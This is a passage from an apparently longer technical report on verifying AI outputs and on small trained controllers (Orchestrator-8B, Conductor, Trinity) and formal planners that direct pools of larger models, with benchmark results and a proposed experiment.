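Here s is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted. As the number of attempts N grows, the chance of success approaches a/s. Suppose 30% of attempts are right and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.41, and the chance of success can't exceed 66% however many attempts the system makes. If the checker accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the limit is 95%.

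Language models that act as judges often accept far more than 20% of wrong answers. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge from a group of eight accepted 50.7% of them. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised this to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, extra calls helped, adding 4.8 points when there were 64 candidates.

Exact procedures have limits too. Iyengar checked how programs that passed a standard set of tests did on a more thorough set. The standard tests missed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are apparently harder to catch. A proof checker also can't confirm that the formal statement it checked is the one the user cared about.

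Someone must also write the checking procedure. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of checking whether an agent had completed a task in desktop software. Code that read the application's stored data agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that looked at screenshots agreed on 95. The language model could miss small errors, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. But the code worked only for tasks whose correct end state someone had specified.

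Other results are about as hard to check as to produce. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that some false claims break a rule of arithmetic or contradict a cited source, but that detecting others takes essentially the same expertise as avoiding them. If legal models give the shop owner conflicting answers about whether the penalty clause is enforceable, a combiner without legal knowledge can only count votes or compare track records. Whether the owner should renew may not have a single right answer, since it depends partly on how much risk the owner is willing to bear.

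Legal citations show how one reply can mix the two kinds of result. Manrique and colleagues classified 5,140 citations in the models' written answers on Colombian law and found that 53.2% were correct. Another 1.6% referred to laws that don't exist, which a database lookup would catch. The remaining 45.2% referred to real laws that didn't support the claim. A lookup would miss these errors, so a checker has to read the law and compare it with the claim.

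### Small models trained to check

Deciding whether a document supports a claim is a bounded task that small models can learn. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short explanation and then a verdict. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 78.1%. An earlier specialist model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4%, and the much larger GPT-4, without special training, scored 75.3%. The small model scored only 57.5% when trained to give a verdict alone, so the explanation added about 21 percentage points.

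The same model would probably miss the shop owner's error. On claims that require arithmetic, it was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra training that included 398 arithmetic examples raised its accuracy to 61.0%. A combiner would do better to pass such sums to a calculator, provided it could detect when a claim required one.

Small checkers can also choose among attempts at long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts, the agent completed 90.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 78.0% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Both figures were lower when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Blind Spots*, which was not trained for the job, chose rather poorly, so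 such training seems to matter more than size.

A checker doesn't have to produce text. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined the scores of 33 judges and other scoring models into a system called Weaver, which chose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, this raised accuracy from 42.9% for the first answer to 72.1%. They then trained a model with 400 million parameters, which outputs only a number, to reproduce Weaver's scores, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy.

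Weaver's result suggests that a good checker can recover much of what vote counting misses on GPQA. But Iyengar found that choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave only about 43% accuracy on a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an older Llama model. A single call to a judge did better, at 46% to 49%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but a checker that works well on one set of questions may not work well on another. The evidence for the 400-million-parameter version has a similar weakness, because its training and test questions came from the same collections.

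Like the fine-tuned controllers, most of these checkers started from broadly trained models. ThinknCheck, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3.

A general assistant would need many such checkers and a way to choose among them. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that language models are unreliable at telling which criteria a rule can settle and which need judgement. On criteria from a working credit agent, they tended to treat matters of judgement as if a rule could settle them. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 24 such criteria. The paper recommends setting the boundary between the two in advance. A lender can do that for credit decisions, but the designers of a general assistant can't list every criterion it will meet.

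### Noticing that results bear on each other

Even perfectly checked results can still lead to a bad reply if nothing connects them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) studied this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using a set of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels ready, and that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter. Each agent also learns one fact that the others don't. The first learns that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill as the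 only remaining choice.

Every fact in the example is true, so checking them one by one would not help. Typed outputs would not help either, because no rule about units links the dam to the bridge. Making that link requires knowing that the released water will raise the river.

Across 15 language models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts at the start. The agents could use a fact once someone mentioned it, but they tended to discuss the facts they all had and failed to share the others. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do. A simple structured procedure for sharing information improved the results substantially.

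The higher figure is partly a result of the design, since the researchers kept generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 could usually solve them with all the facts. Still, the contrast favours a routed system that collects every result in one place over one that leaves the specialists to exchange messages with each other. Ordinary code can collect the results, but it isn't enough to draw the conclusion, and models given every fact scored from 43.5% to 98.1% at that step.

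Rules written in advance can cover only the connections that designers foresee. To find the others, the controller could pass all the results to a capable model in its pool, much as Sakana AI's Trinity gives one of its models the role of verifier. The shop owner's pool has no such model, so the controller has to notice those connections itself.

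## What small trained controllers have shown

Three controllers trained in 2025 are the best evidence that a small model can direct much larger ones. Orchestrator-8B has 8 billion parameters, Conductor has 7 billion and Trinity has 0.6 billion. On most of its developers' tests, each outscored the commercial models it called. Their small size doesn't make them narrow. Newer models have overtaken the models used in these experiments, so the differences between set-ups matter more than the scores.

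### Learning when to call a stronger model

Nvidia's Orchestrator-8B began as Qwen3-8B, a general chat model. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025, *ToolOrchestra*) trained it to work in turns, up to 50 per task. In each turn it reasons in writing, calls one tool or model and reads the result.

Its pool contains basic tools, such as web search and a program that runs code, and models that specialise in maths or programming. It also contains four general models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The controller chooses among the models using descriptions that another language model wrote after examining each model's work on ten tasks.

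The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely. The controller attempted each task several times, and the training program compared the attempts:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

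The actual rewards could take values other than 1 or 0. A wrong answer earned nothing, while a right answer earned more if it cost less, took less time or used the tools the user preferred. For example, an employee with confidential files might ask the controller to avoid outside services. Su and colleagues also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task so the controller couldn't rely on one fixed routine.

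### The pool's share of the gain

Su and colleagues used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many academic fields. FRAMES contains questions whose answers draw on 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service in telecoms, retail and air travel. The table gives percentage scores.

| Set-up | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
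| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with the full pool | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B with the full pool | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 with the full pool | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, access to the full pool raised the untrained model's score by 25.9 points, and training added another 6.5. The pool therefore accounts for 80% of the total gain on that benchmark, 85% on FRAMES and 80% on τ²-Bench. These shares are calculated by adding the pool first and the training second. Su and colleagues don't report how the trained controller does with basic tools alone, so it isn't clear how much the training would help without larger models to call.

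The untrained Qwen3-8B did well with the full pool largely by relying on GPT-5, which it called six times per task on average. A one-line controller that forwards every question to GPT-5 would have done better, scoring roughly the 35.1% that GPT-5 achieved with basic tools. The untrained model scored 4.5 points below that baseline, and the trained version, Orchestrator-8B, scored 2.0 points above it. The difference in cost was proportionally larger. Averaged over the first two tests, Orchestrator-8B cost 9.2 cents per task, while GPT-5 with basic tools cost 30.2 cents.

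GPT-5 scored 21.2% as controller, lower than the 23.4% it scored when answering without any tools. As controller, it called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times per task and another copy of itself 2.7 times. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 34.6% as controller of the same pool. GPT-5's low score seems to come from delegating too often to the weaker GPT-5-mini, so it is limited evidence that GPT-5 lacks the knowledge to direct other models.

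Orchestrator-8B rarely used the specialist models in its pool. It made about 4.9 calls to other models per task, and 4.6 of these went to general models.

### Models the controller had not met

Su and colleagues then replaced the models in the pool with ones absent from Orchestrator-8B's training, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemma 3. The controller could rely only on descriptions of the new models.

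| Controller of the unfamiliar pool | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.8 | 53.6 | 43.4 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |

Orchestrator-8B still had the best score on every test. It also beat Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with basic tools, which scored 19.8%, 63.5% and 46.0%. Training helped more with this pool than with the original one, especially on FRAMES, where it added 38.9 points instead of 7.4. This is probably because the untrained model could no longer rely on GPT-5 and had to choose well.

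However, the same controller lost 15.1 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the pool changed, more than twice what training had added with the original pool. The new models were also of the same kinds as those in training (chat, programming and maths), so the result doesn't show that the controller could learn to use a new kind of worker, such as the shop owner's clause finder, from a description.

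### Writing the plan in advance

Conductor, from Sakana AI, writes its whole plan before any other model starts work. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, built it from Qwen2.5-7B. Its output is three lists with up to five entries each:

- the number of the model to call at each step
- the instruction for that model, in plain English
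- the earlier results that the model may read

The task in one problem was to find how much more Pam paid for five tickets at a 30% discount than Susan paid for four at a 25% discount. Conductor assigned one model to calculate Susan's bill, another to calculate Pam's, and a third to read both results and find the difference. A program runs the steps in order and returns the last model's answer, so only the workers combine results.

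The pool held GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open workers with 27 to 32 billion parameters (two were the same model, with and without extended reasoning). A plan earned 0 if the program could not read the lists, 0.5 if it could but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. The training set had only 960 problems, but Conductor wrote 64 plans each time it was given one, about 51,000 in all. The table compares Conductor's scores with those of the best single worker on each test, with every model allowed to reason at length.

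| Test | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | GPT-5, 99.0 | 99.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | GPT-5, 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | GPT-5, 42.2 | 44.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-5, 82.9 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | GPT-5, 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37.5 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8 | 87.5 |

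Conductor came first on all seven tests, by small margins. On AIME, which has only 30 questions, the margin was less than one question. Conductor averaged 77.3 and GPT-5 averaged 74.8. A controller that only sent each test to the worker that did best on it would have averaged 75.8, so picking the right model for each type of question could explain about two-fifths of the improvement over GPT-5.

Another comparison suggests that selection was the main source of the gain. GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6 across AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. The average rose to 69.8 when GPT-5 carried out every step of Conductor's plans, and to 72.9 when Conductor could choose among all the workers.

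The lead was larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers and minimal reasoning. Under these limits, Conductor averaged 72.4 on the first four tests in the table, while the best worker, Gemini, averaged 64.1. Some of that difference came from extra computation, since Conductor's plans used about three calls per question. Giving Gemini five times the output limit raised its average to 67.6.

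### Better instructions from a larger controller

Nielsen and colleagues tested what the written instructions contributed by training another version of Conductor that chose models but gave them all the same instruction, to solve the user's question. Under the tight limits, its score on LiveCodeBench dropped from 64.3 to 58.6, while its scores on the other three tests fell by less than a point. The programming problems have many constraints and formatting rules, so a good instruction has more to cover.

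A 3-billion-parameter version trained by the same recipe settled on the same three workers as the 7-billion version, but did worse on LiveCodeBench because its instructions were poorer. In one maths example, the user had asked for the final answer without working. The smaller controller passed this request on to the first model, which left the later models little to check. The extra size therefore improved the controller's planning but not its selection of workers.

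Poor instructions did limited damage because the workers were not confined to them. In the ticket problem, the instructions left out the full ticket price, so the workers must have taken it from the user's question. This helps explain why Conductor could be small even though a weak planner did so much harm in *PEAR*, where the executors had to follow the plan exactly.

Strong general models with no training for the job made worse controllers than Conductor. Given the same pool, GPT-5 averaged 60.0 on four of the tests, compared with Conductor's 75.6. GPT-5 relied too much on the weaker open models, for example by giving one the final check, which often spoiled the answer's format. Restricting it to the three commercial workers raised its average to 70.0, and Gemini reached 71.6 with the same restriction. Gemini matched Conductor on AIME and GPQA Diamond but fell behind mainly on LiveCodeBench,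 because it didn't account for Claude's weakness on those problems. Training can teach a controller such facts about particular workers, which general knowledge doesn't include.

In the experiment most relevant to open release, Conductor used only the open workers, which anyone could download. Nielsen and colleagues had first given it a little more training with random subsets of the worker pool. It outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, with all the models limited to short answers. But the open workers were all general chat models, so a tier restricted to narrow models would exclude them too.

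### Moving the planning into the pool

Trinity, also from Sakana AI, doesn't write plans at all. It uses Qwen3-0.6B as its base and has the same seven workers as Conductor (Xu, Sun and colleagues, *TRINITY*, 2025). Each turn has three steps.

1. Qwen3-0.6B processes the question and the conversation so far, which produces an internal state of 1,024 numbers. The system discards any text it writes.
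2. A decision layer converts those numbers into ten scores, one for each of the seven workers and one for each of three roles. This takes 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 weights.
3. A program sends the conversation to the chosen worker with instructions for the chosen role. A Thinker plans or criticises, a Worker carries out part of the task, and a Verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision.

The process stops when a Verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. Training used an evolutionary method to adjust only the decision layer and 9,216 scaling factors inside Qwen3-0.6B. Each round creates slightly different versions of these numbers, runs each version on sample problems, and blends the best ones to start the next round.

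With no tight limit on answer length, Trinity scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench and GPT-5 scored 83.8%. Trinity's advantage was smaller on tests it had not trained on. With a tight limit, it beat the best worker on AIME by 3.3 points, or one question, and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on BigCodeBench.

Trinity contributes very little information. Each turn, it chooses one of seven workers and one of three roles, which takes log₂(21) ≈ 4.4 bits. Five turns come to less than 22 bits, too few to encode three characters of ordinary text. No plan for an unfamiliar problem could fit into that, so any plan must come from the worker that Trinity calls. Xu and colleagues designed the roles to shift complex skills from the controller to the pool of workers.

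They also removed parts of the design to measure what each contributed. The averages cover MATH500, MMLU, RLPR and LiveCodeBench.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 70.4 |
| No Thinker role | 68.7 |
| No roles at all | 67.0 |
| All three roles, but always GPT-5 | 66.0 |

Removing the Thinker lowered performance by only 1.7 points and slightly improved the score on MMLU. This doesn't show that planning is unimportant, because a general model in the Worker role receives the whole question and can still plan its own answer. If the workers were the shop owner's five narrow models, none of them could compare the forecast with the minimum purchase, whatever role Trinity assigned.

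It is harder to judge how much Trinity itself draws on Qwen3-0.6B's knowledge. A simple classifier using the model's internal states identified which of the four tests a question came from with perfect accuracy. But a LiveCodeBench problem looks nothing like a multiple-choice question, so the format alone might be enough to identify the test. One could check this by replacing Qwen3-0.6B with a program that counts words, training a decision layer on those counts, and comparing the scores.

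Like Conductor, Trinity did better as a controller than a general model that had not been trained for the job. When Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the workers and roles, its scores on the individual tests averaged 53.8, although they report 64.1 in their discussion.

### The same controller with weaker workers

Two follow-ups from 2026 give more detail about the pool. In *E³-ORCH* (September 2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues trained a controller from Qwen2.5-7B. The controller sets one intermediate goal at a time, splits it into subtasks, runs the independent ones in parallel, and uses the results to choose the next goal. To identify which decisions helped, the training program returned to selected points in an attempt, tried a different goal or plan, and compared what followed.

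During training, all the workers were also copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues then tested the controller with those workers and, separately, with GPT-5-mini in their place. The table compares the system with a single worker that had the same tools but no controller. GAIA tests AI assistants on research tasks.

| Test | One Qwen2.5-7B | Controller with Qwen2.5-7B workers | One GPT-5-mini | Controller with GPT-5-mini workers |
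|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.5 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 26.2 |
| GAIA | 3.1 | 20.5 | 29.1 | 45.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 |

The controller helped both kinds of worker substantially, and it raised the small model's scores on the first two tests more than fivefold. But these gains did not make up for the difference between weak and strong workers. A single GPT-5-mini without a controller beat the complete system of 7-billion-parameter models on all seven of the researchers' tests.

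Uno-Orchestra gives more weight to training. Its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 48.1% on 13 tests before it was trained as a controller. Cui and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 61,000 successful examples from a stronger controller, which raised the average to 61.3%. Reinforcement learning on harder problems then raised the average to 77.0%. The pool stayed the same throughout, so the 28.9-point improvement came from better control.

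A controller that forwarded every problem to the best worker might well have been more accurate than Uno-Orchestra, though also more expensive. Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5% on AIME problems with a pool that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-5 scored 90.8% by itself on the 2025 AIME when it could reason at length. The two sets of problems and the limits on computation differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

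Cui and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter controller. It nearly matched the larger one after the imitation stage but gained less from reinforcement learning, and the shortfall was largest on tasks that involve tools and many steps. This fits the comparison between the two sizes of Conductor. A smaller controller can learn to format delegations and choose workers reasonably, but it seems to manage long tasks less well.

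Trained controllers may transfer less well than their developers' tests suggest. When Cui and colleagues ran ToolOrchestra for comparison with their own system, it averaged about 44% on the 13 tests, less than their untrained base model. This is weak evidence, because researchers seldom tune a rival's system as carefully as their own, but it makes the good results with unfamiliar models seem less reliable.

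### Two readings of the results

On one reading, these systems show that a controller need not be as capable as the models it controls. Qwen3-8B scored 3.2% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but after training it directed a system that scored 37.1%. Trinity's trained part has fewer than 20,000 parameters, yet it gets better results from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude than any of them gets alone. If "general" in the five-premise argument meant "as strong as a leading model", premise 4 would be false.

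The other reading is that these systems moved the general reasoning rather than removing it. The controllers had some of it from the start, because every base model had broad training. Conductor's 960 training problems and the small training set for DeOrch's planner could teach those controllers how to delegate, but not what tickets or discounts are.

The models in the pool did more of the reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues found that Conductor sometimes handed over its own job, which they called "task abdication". For example, it asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to devise the subtasks and direct the other models. Even when Conductor kept the job, its instructions could have almost no content. For a problem about finding the cheapest spanning tree in a network, its five steps amounted to understanding the problem, analysing the network, developing a strategy, writing the program and testing it. That outline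 would fit nearly any programming problem. A worker supplied the strategy, which was the hard part.

General models also helped train these controllers. GPT-5 judged Orchestrator-8B's answers, and a stronger controller provided Uno-Orchestra's examples. For open release, needing a larger model during training matters less than needing GPT-5 in the pool during use, because training is finished before anyone downloads the controller.

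Both readings are correct, because the first is about strength and the second is about breadth. The evidence for the first is good. The experiments provide no evidence against the second, since every system had a broadly trained base and a pool in which at least some workers could reason about almost any question. The results therefore make it plausible that a modest general model can control a much stronger pool. They don't show whether a narrow model can, or whether either kind of controller could build a general assistant from narrow workers.

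### The missing experiment

The combinations that researchers have tried can be sorted by the breadth of the controller and of the pool.

| | Pool with general models | Pool of narrow models only |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller with a general base** | Orchestrator-8B, Conductor, Trinity, E³-Orch, Uno-Orchestra | HuggingGPT, approximately |
| **Narrowly trained controller** | A rule that forwards everything to one model | None of these systems |

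Only the lower right cell would test the argument about open release. Cui and colleagues tried Uno-Orchestra with a weaker pool, ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, but this is not a substitute because even the smallest was a general chat model. Nielsen and colleagues describe workers other than language models, such as systems for biology or robotics, as an unexplored extension of Conductor.

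HuggingGPT's pool of workers is the closest match, since most of them handled one type of task. Its controllers were general language models. The weaker ones did badly, but they dated from 2023 and had no training in delegation. The untrained Qwen3-8B with basic tools is another partial match, because its tools, search and a code interpreter, cannot reason about a question. It scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 40.7% on τ²-Bench. Humanity's Last Exam is an unfair test of such a pool, though, because perhaps no controller could answer its questions with those tools.

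A direct experiment would need four parts.

1. **A narrow pool.** The researchers would test every worker outside its speciality and exclude any that could do a broad range of other tasks. Many specialists fine-tuned from chat models would probably fail this check.
2. **Two controllers with the same design and the same training in delegation.** One would start from a general base model. The other would start from random weights, or from a base trained on text about only a few subjects.
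3. **Requests from subjects that neither controller met while learning to delegate.** These should include requests like the shop owner's, in which an important step goes unmentioned.
4. **A ceiling.** People or a strong general model would try many plans for each request, to estimate what the best possible controller could do with the same pool.

If the narrow controller came close to the ceiling, that would be strong evidence against premise 3 or premise 4. If it failed while the general one succeeded, the researchers would still have to find out why. A controller that starts from random weights must learn English from its training examples, so it might fail because it can't read the request rather than because it knows too little about contracts. Starting from a base model that reads well but has seen text on only a few subjects would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a model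 can hardly learn everyday English without learning something about everyday life.

Researchers could also learn a good deal from a much cheaper test. They could remove every general model from Orchestrator-8B's pool, without retraining the controller, and give it requests that the remaining specialists and tools can complete together. This would show whether a small general controller can supply the missing steps itself when it cannot call a general model such as GPT-5. It would not settle whether a narrow controller is enough, because Orchestrator-8B's base model is general.

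## Systems with no general model in charge

Every trained controller in the experiments started from a general base model, so the experiments did not test premise 4, that only a general model supplies the broad knowledge and reasoning a controller needs. Some designs instead put a search algorithm, a fixed program, a person or a network of services in charge. These designs still need broad knowledge, and whether they refute the premise depends on where they get it.

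### Planning by search

A formal planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Shakey, a robot from around 1970, had one. Planners today usually read two files written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). According to the survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), the domain file holds the fixed rules, including the possible actions, and the problem file holds the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the planner can use it, and effects, which become true afterwards.

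A domain file for the shop owner's system might contain these two actions, where d stands for any document.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| translate(d) | The system has the text of d, and d is in Portuguese | The system has d in English |
| find-terms(d) | The system has d in English | The system has the terms of d |

Suppose the system starts with the Portuguese text of a contract, and the goal is to find the contract's terms. Find-terms needs an English version, so the planner first uses translate, which adds one to the state. It can then use find-terms to achieve the goal. Translation isn't part of the goal, but the planner includes it because no other action would satisfy the precondition of find-terms.

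A planner could supply the shop owner's missing comparison in the same way. Someone would have to add an action called "advise on renewal" whose precondition is that the system has the yearly shortfall, another that subtracts yearly sales from the yearly minimum, and a third that converts a monthly figure to a yearly one. The planner would then include the multiplication by 12 without information about why minimum purchases matter to shops, because whoever wrote the domain file knew why and encoded that knowledge as a precondition.

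A planner does not use the meanings of the words in its files. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave planners and language models 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks and transporting packages. They then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. The strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks either way. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93.

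Formal planning separates reasoning from broad knowledge, whereas Premise 4 assumes that only a general model can supply the two together. A search algorithm does the reasoning and works in any domain, but people must supply the knowledge of each one. A general assistant built this way would need domain files on supply contracts, rashes, leaking roofs and everything else its users might ask about.

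The files would also have to simplify the world. Classical planning, the standard form, assumes that every action has a predictable effect, that the planner has complete information about the state, and that nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. A text reader that sometimes fails on a blurred photograph breaks the first assumption. The usual remedy is to check the state after each step and plan again if it isn't as expected.

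### Language models as translators

Few users can write PDDL, so *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to translate their English requests into it. A human expert wrote the domain file once. For each request, GPT-4 wrote the problem file, the planner Fast Downward found a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English.

One request was to rearrange a stack of five blocks into a given order. When GPT-4 planned the moves itself, its fourth step put block 2 on block 5, although its second step had already put block 3 there. The planner produced a correct plan of 12 actions. When GPT-4 translated the request for the planner without an example to follow, it invented a term that wasn't in the domain file and left out the fact that block 1 was on the table. With one worked example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

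Liu and colleagues tested 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each arrangement produced a correct plan. GPT-4 had a worked example in both arrangements.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0 | 100 |
| Stacking blocks | 30 | 90 |
| Painting floor tiles | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50 | 100 |
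| Moving crates with hoists | 25 | 85 |
| Building towers | 0 | 20 |
| Changing tyres | 15 | 90 |

GPT-4 alone planned 24 of the 140 tasks correctly, and with the planner it planned 97. In 2023 this was good evidence that language models needed outside help to plan, but it no longer is. In the 360-task comparison, GPT-3.5 solved none and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, 11 more than Scorpion Maidu. Formal planners keep two advantages. They never return a plan that breaks the rules in the domain file, and they need much less hardware. Corrêa and colleagues ran theirs with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB on specialised chips.

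Later work has made the translation more dependable. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of a company that tests video games. More than half the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and had not seen the domain files. Six language models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

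Of the 90 goals, 45 were deliberately impossible to express in the supplied domain file, and the correct response was to say so. Each model wrongly produced a formal goal for only two to four of these. A translator that reliably detects what its domain file can't express is valuable because it keeps the planner from solving the wrong problem. But someone still has to extend the file to cover the missing goals. Balyo and colleagues still rely on experts for that, which is practical in their business because one domain file serves hundreds of tests of the same game.

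The translator can be a small model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to write problem files for 13 domains. Of the files that followed PDDL's grammar, a planner could solve 9.7% before training and 80.1% after. A typical failure was a delivery problem that listed the truck, the package and both places but omitted the road between them, so the truck could never leave. The English descriptions came from templates that stated every such fact in a regular form, which makes them much easier to translate than a shop owner's message. When users leave out the road themselves, the translator has to detect the omission and ask about the road or look it up. For a household robot, *L3M+P* (2025) keeps a running record of the state of the home, so that a user doesn't have to describe it with every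 request.

In all these systems, a language model interprets the request but doesn't make the plan. It would be hard to call Llama 3.1-8B the model in charge, because it can't add a step to the plan or choose a worker, and the user can check the stated goal for misreadings before anything runs. A strict reader could still say that the system depends on a general model, since Llama had broad training before it learned PDDL.

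### Replacing the human author

*TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the expert as well. Its system plans household tasks in a simulated home, such as fetching an object and putting it somewhere else. A language model turns the instruction into conditions that the finished state must meet. If an object is missing, the model uses its knowledge of where people keep things to suggest where to look next. The model also wrote a short program for each type of action, giving the preconditions and effects, and it discards actions that look irrelevant to keep the search manageable. An ordinary search algorithm then finds the plan.

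With a GPT model in these roles, TESS completed 71.4% of tasks involving unfamiliar objects, while the best of six other methods that prompted a language model completed 47.8%. TESS had no advantage on unfamiliar kinds of task, completing 74.7% compared with 75.0% for the best other method.

A general model replaced the human author here, which supports premise 4. But the model doesn't have to be present for all of this work. It wrote the action programs once, and they run without it. A general model could likewise write thousands of domain files in advance, and a planner could use them later on a computer with no general model installed. The running system would contain only text files and a search program, and for a question about what people can build from downloaded parts, that matters more than where the knowledge came from.

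### Workflows written in advance

A fixed workflow, such as a contract-checking program that a firm might sell to shops, is simpler than a planner because its designers break the task into steps themselves. They also supply all of its broad knowledge.

How far a library of such workflows could go depends on how often people ask for the same things. Suppose there are a million kinds of request, and that the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, though nobody has shown that requests to assistants do. The share of requests that the n most common kinds account for is then about

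(ln n + 0.58) / (ln 1,000,000 + 0.58)

Under this assumption, a library of 1,000 workflows would cover 52% of requests, 10,000 would cover 68% and 100,000 would cover 84%, a gain of 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Even with the largest of these libraries, a company would fail on about one request in six. A smaller library would be enough if requests repeat more often than assumed, but no library of practical size would be enough if most requests are unusual. A general model could write the workflows cheaply, but it would have to anticipate the rare requests, and the company would still have to pay for testing the code.

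The library also needs a component that recognises which workflow a request calls for. That is selection, and it needn't involve planning.

### Many narrow planners

Another way to cover more subjects is to give each one its own planner. One planner might have a domain file on contracts, another on sales and stock, and another on travel. Each is narrow in both its task and its knowledge, but 30 of them could cover a good deal of ordinary life.

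Domain planners have difficulty with requests that span more than one domain. Thirty domains form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs and 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 triples, and a request might involve any of them. The shop owner's request involves both contracts and sales. The contracts planner can find the minimum purchase and the sales planner can produce a forecast, but comparing the two falls outside both planners' domains.

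Writing a special file for every combination would be impractical, but it may not be necessary. If the 30 files use a common vocabulary, a single planner can load several of them together. An effect from one file can then satisfy a precondition in another, even if nobody planned for the pair. For example, if the sales file has an action that produces "yearly demand" and the contracts file has an action that needs it, the planner's search will connect the two actions.

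People would have to write extra rules only for combinations of domains that need a step of their own. Suppose one pair in ten and one triple in fifty do. Thirty domains would then need about 125 extra rules, which a small team could manage. Three hundred domains would form 44,850 pairs and 4,455,100 triples, and at the same rates they would need about 94,000 extra rules, or about 750 times as many for ten times the domains. The true rates are unknown, and they would probably fall as domains became more specialised, because few requests would involve two narrow domains such as beekeeping and maritime insurance.

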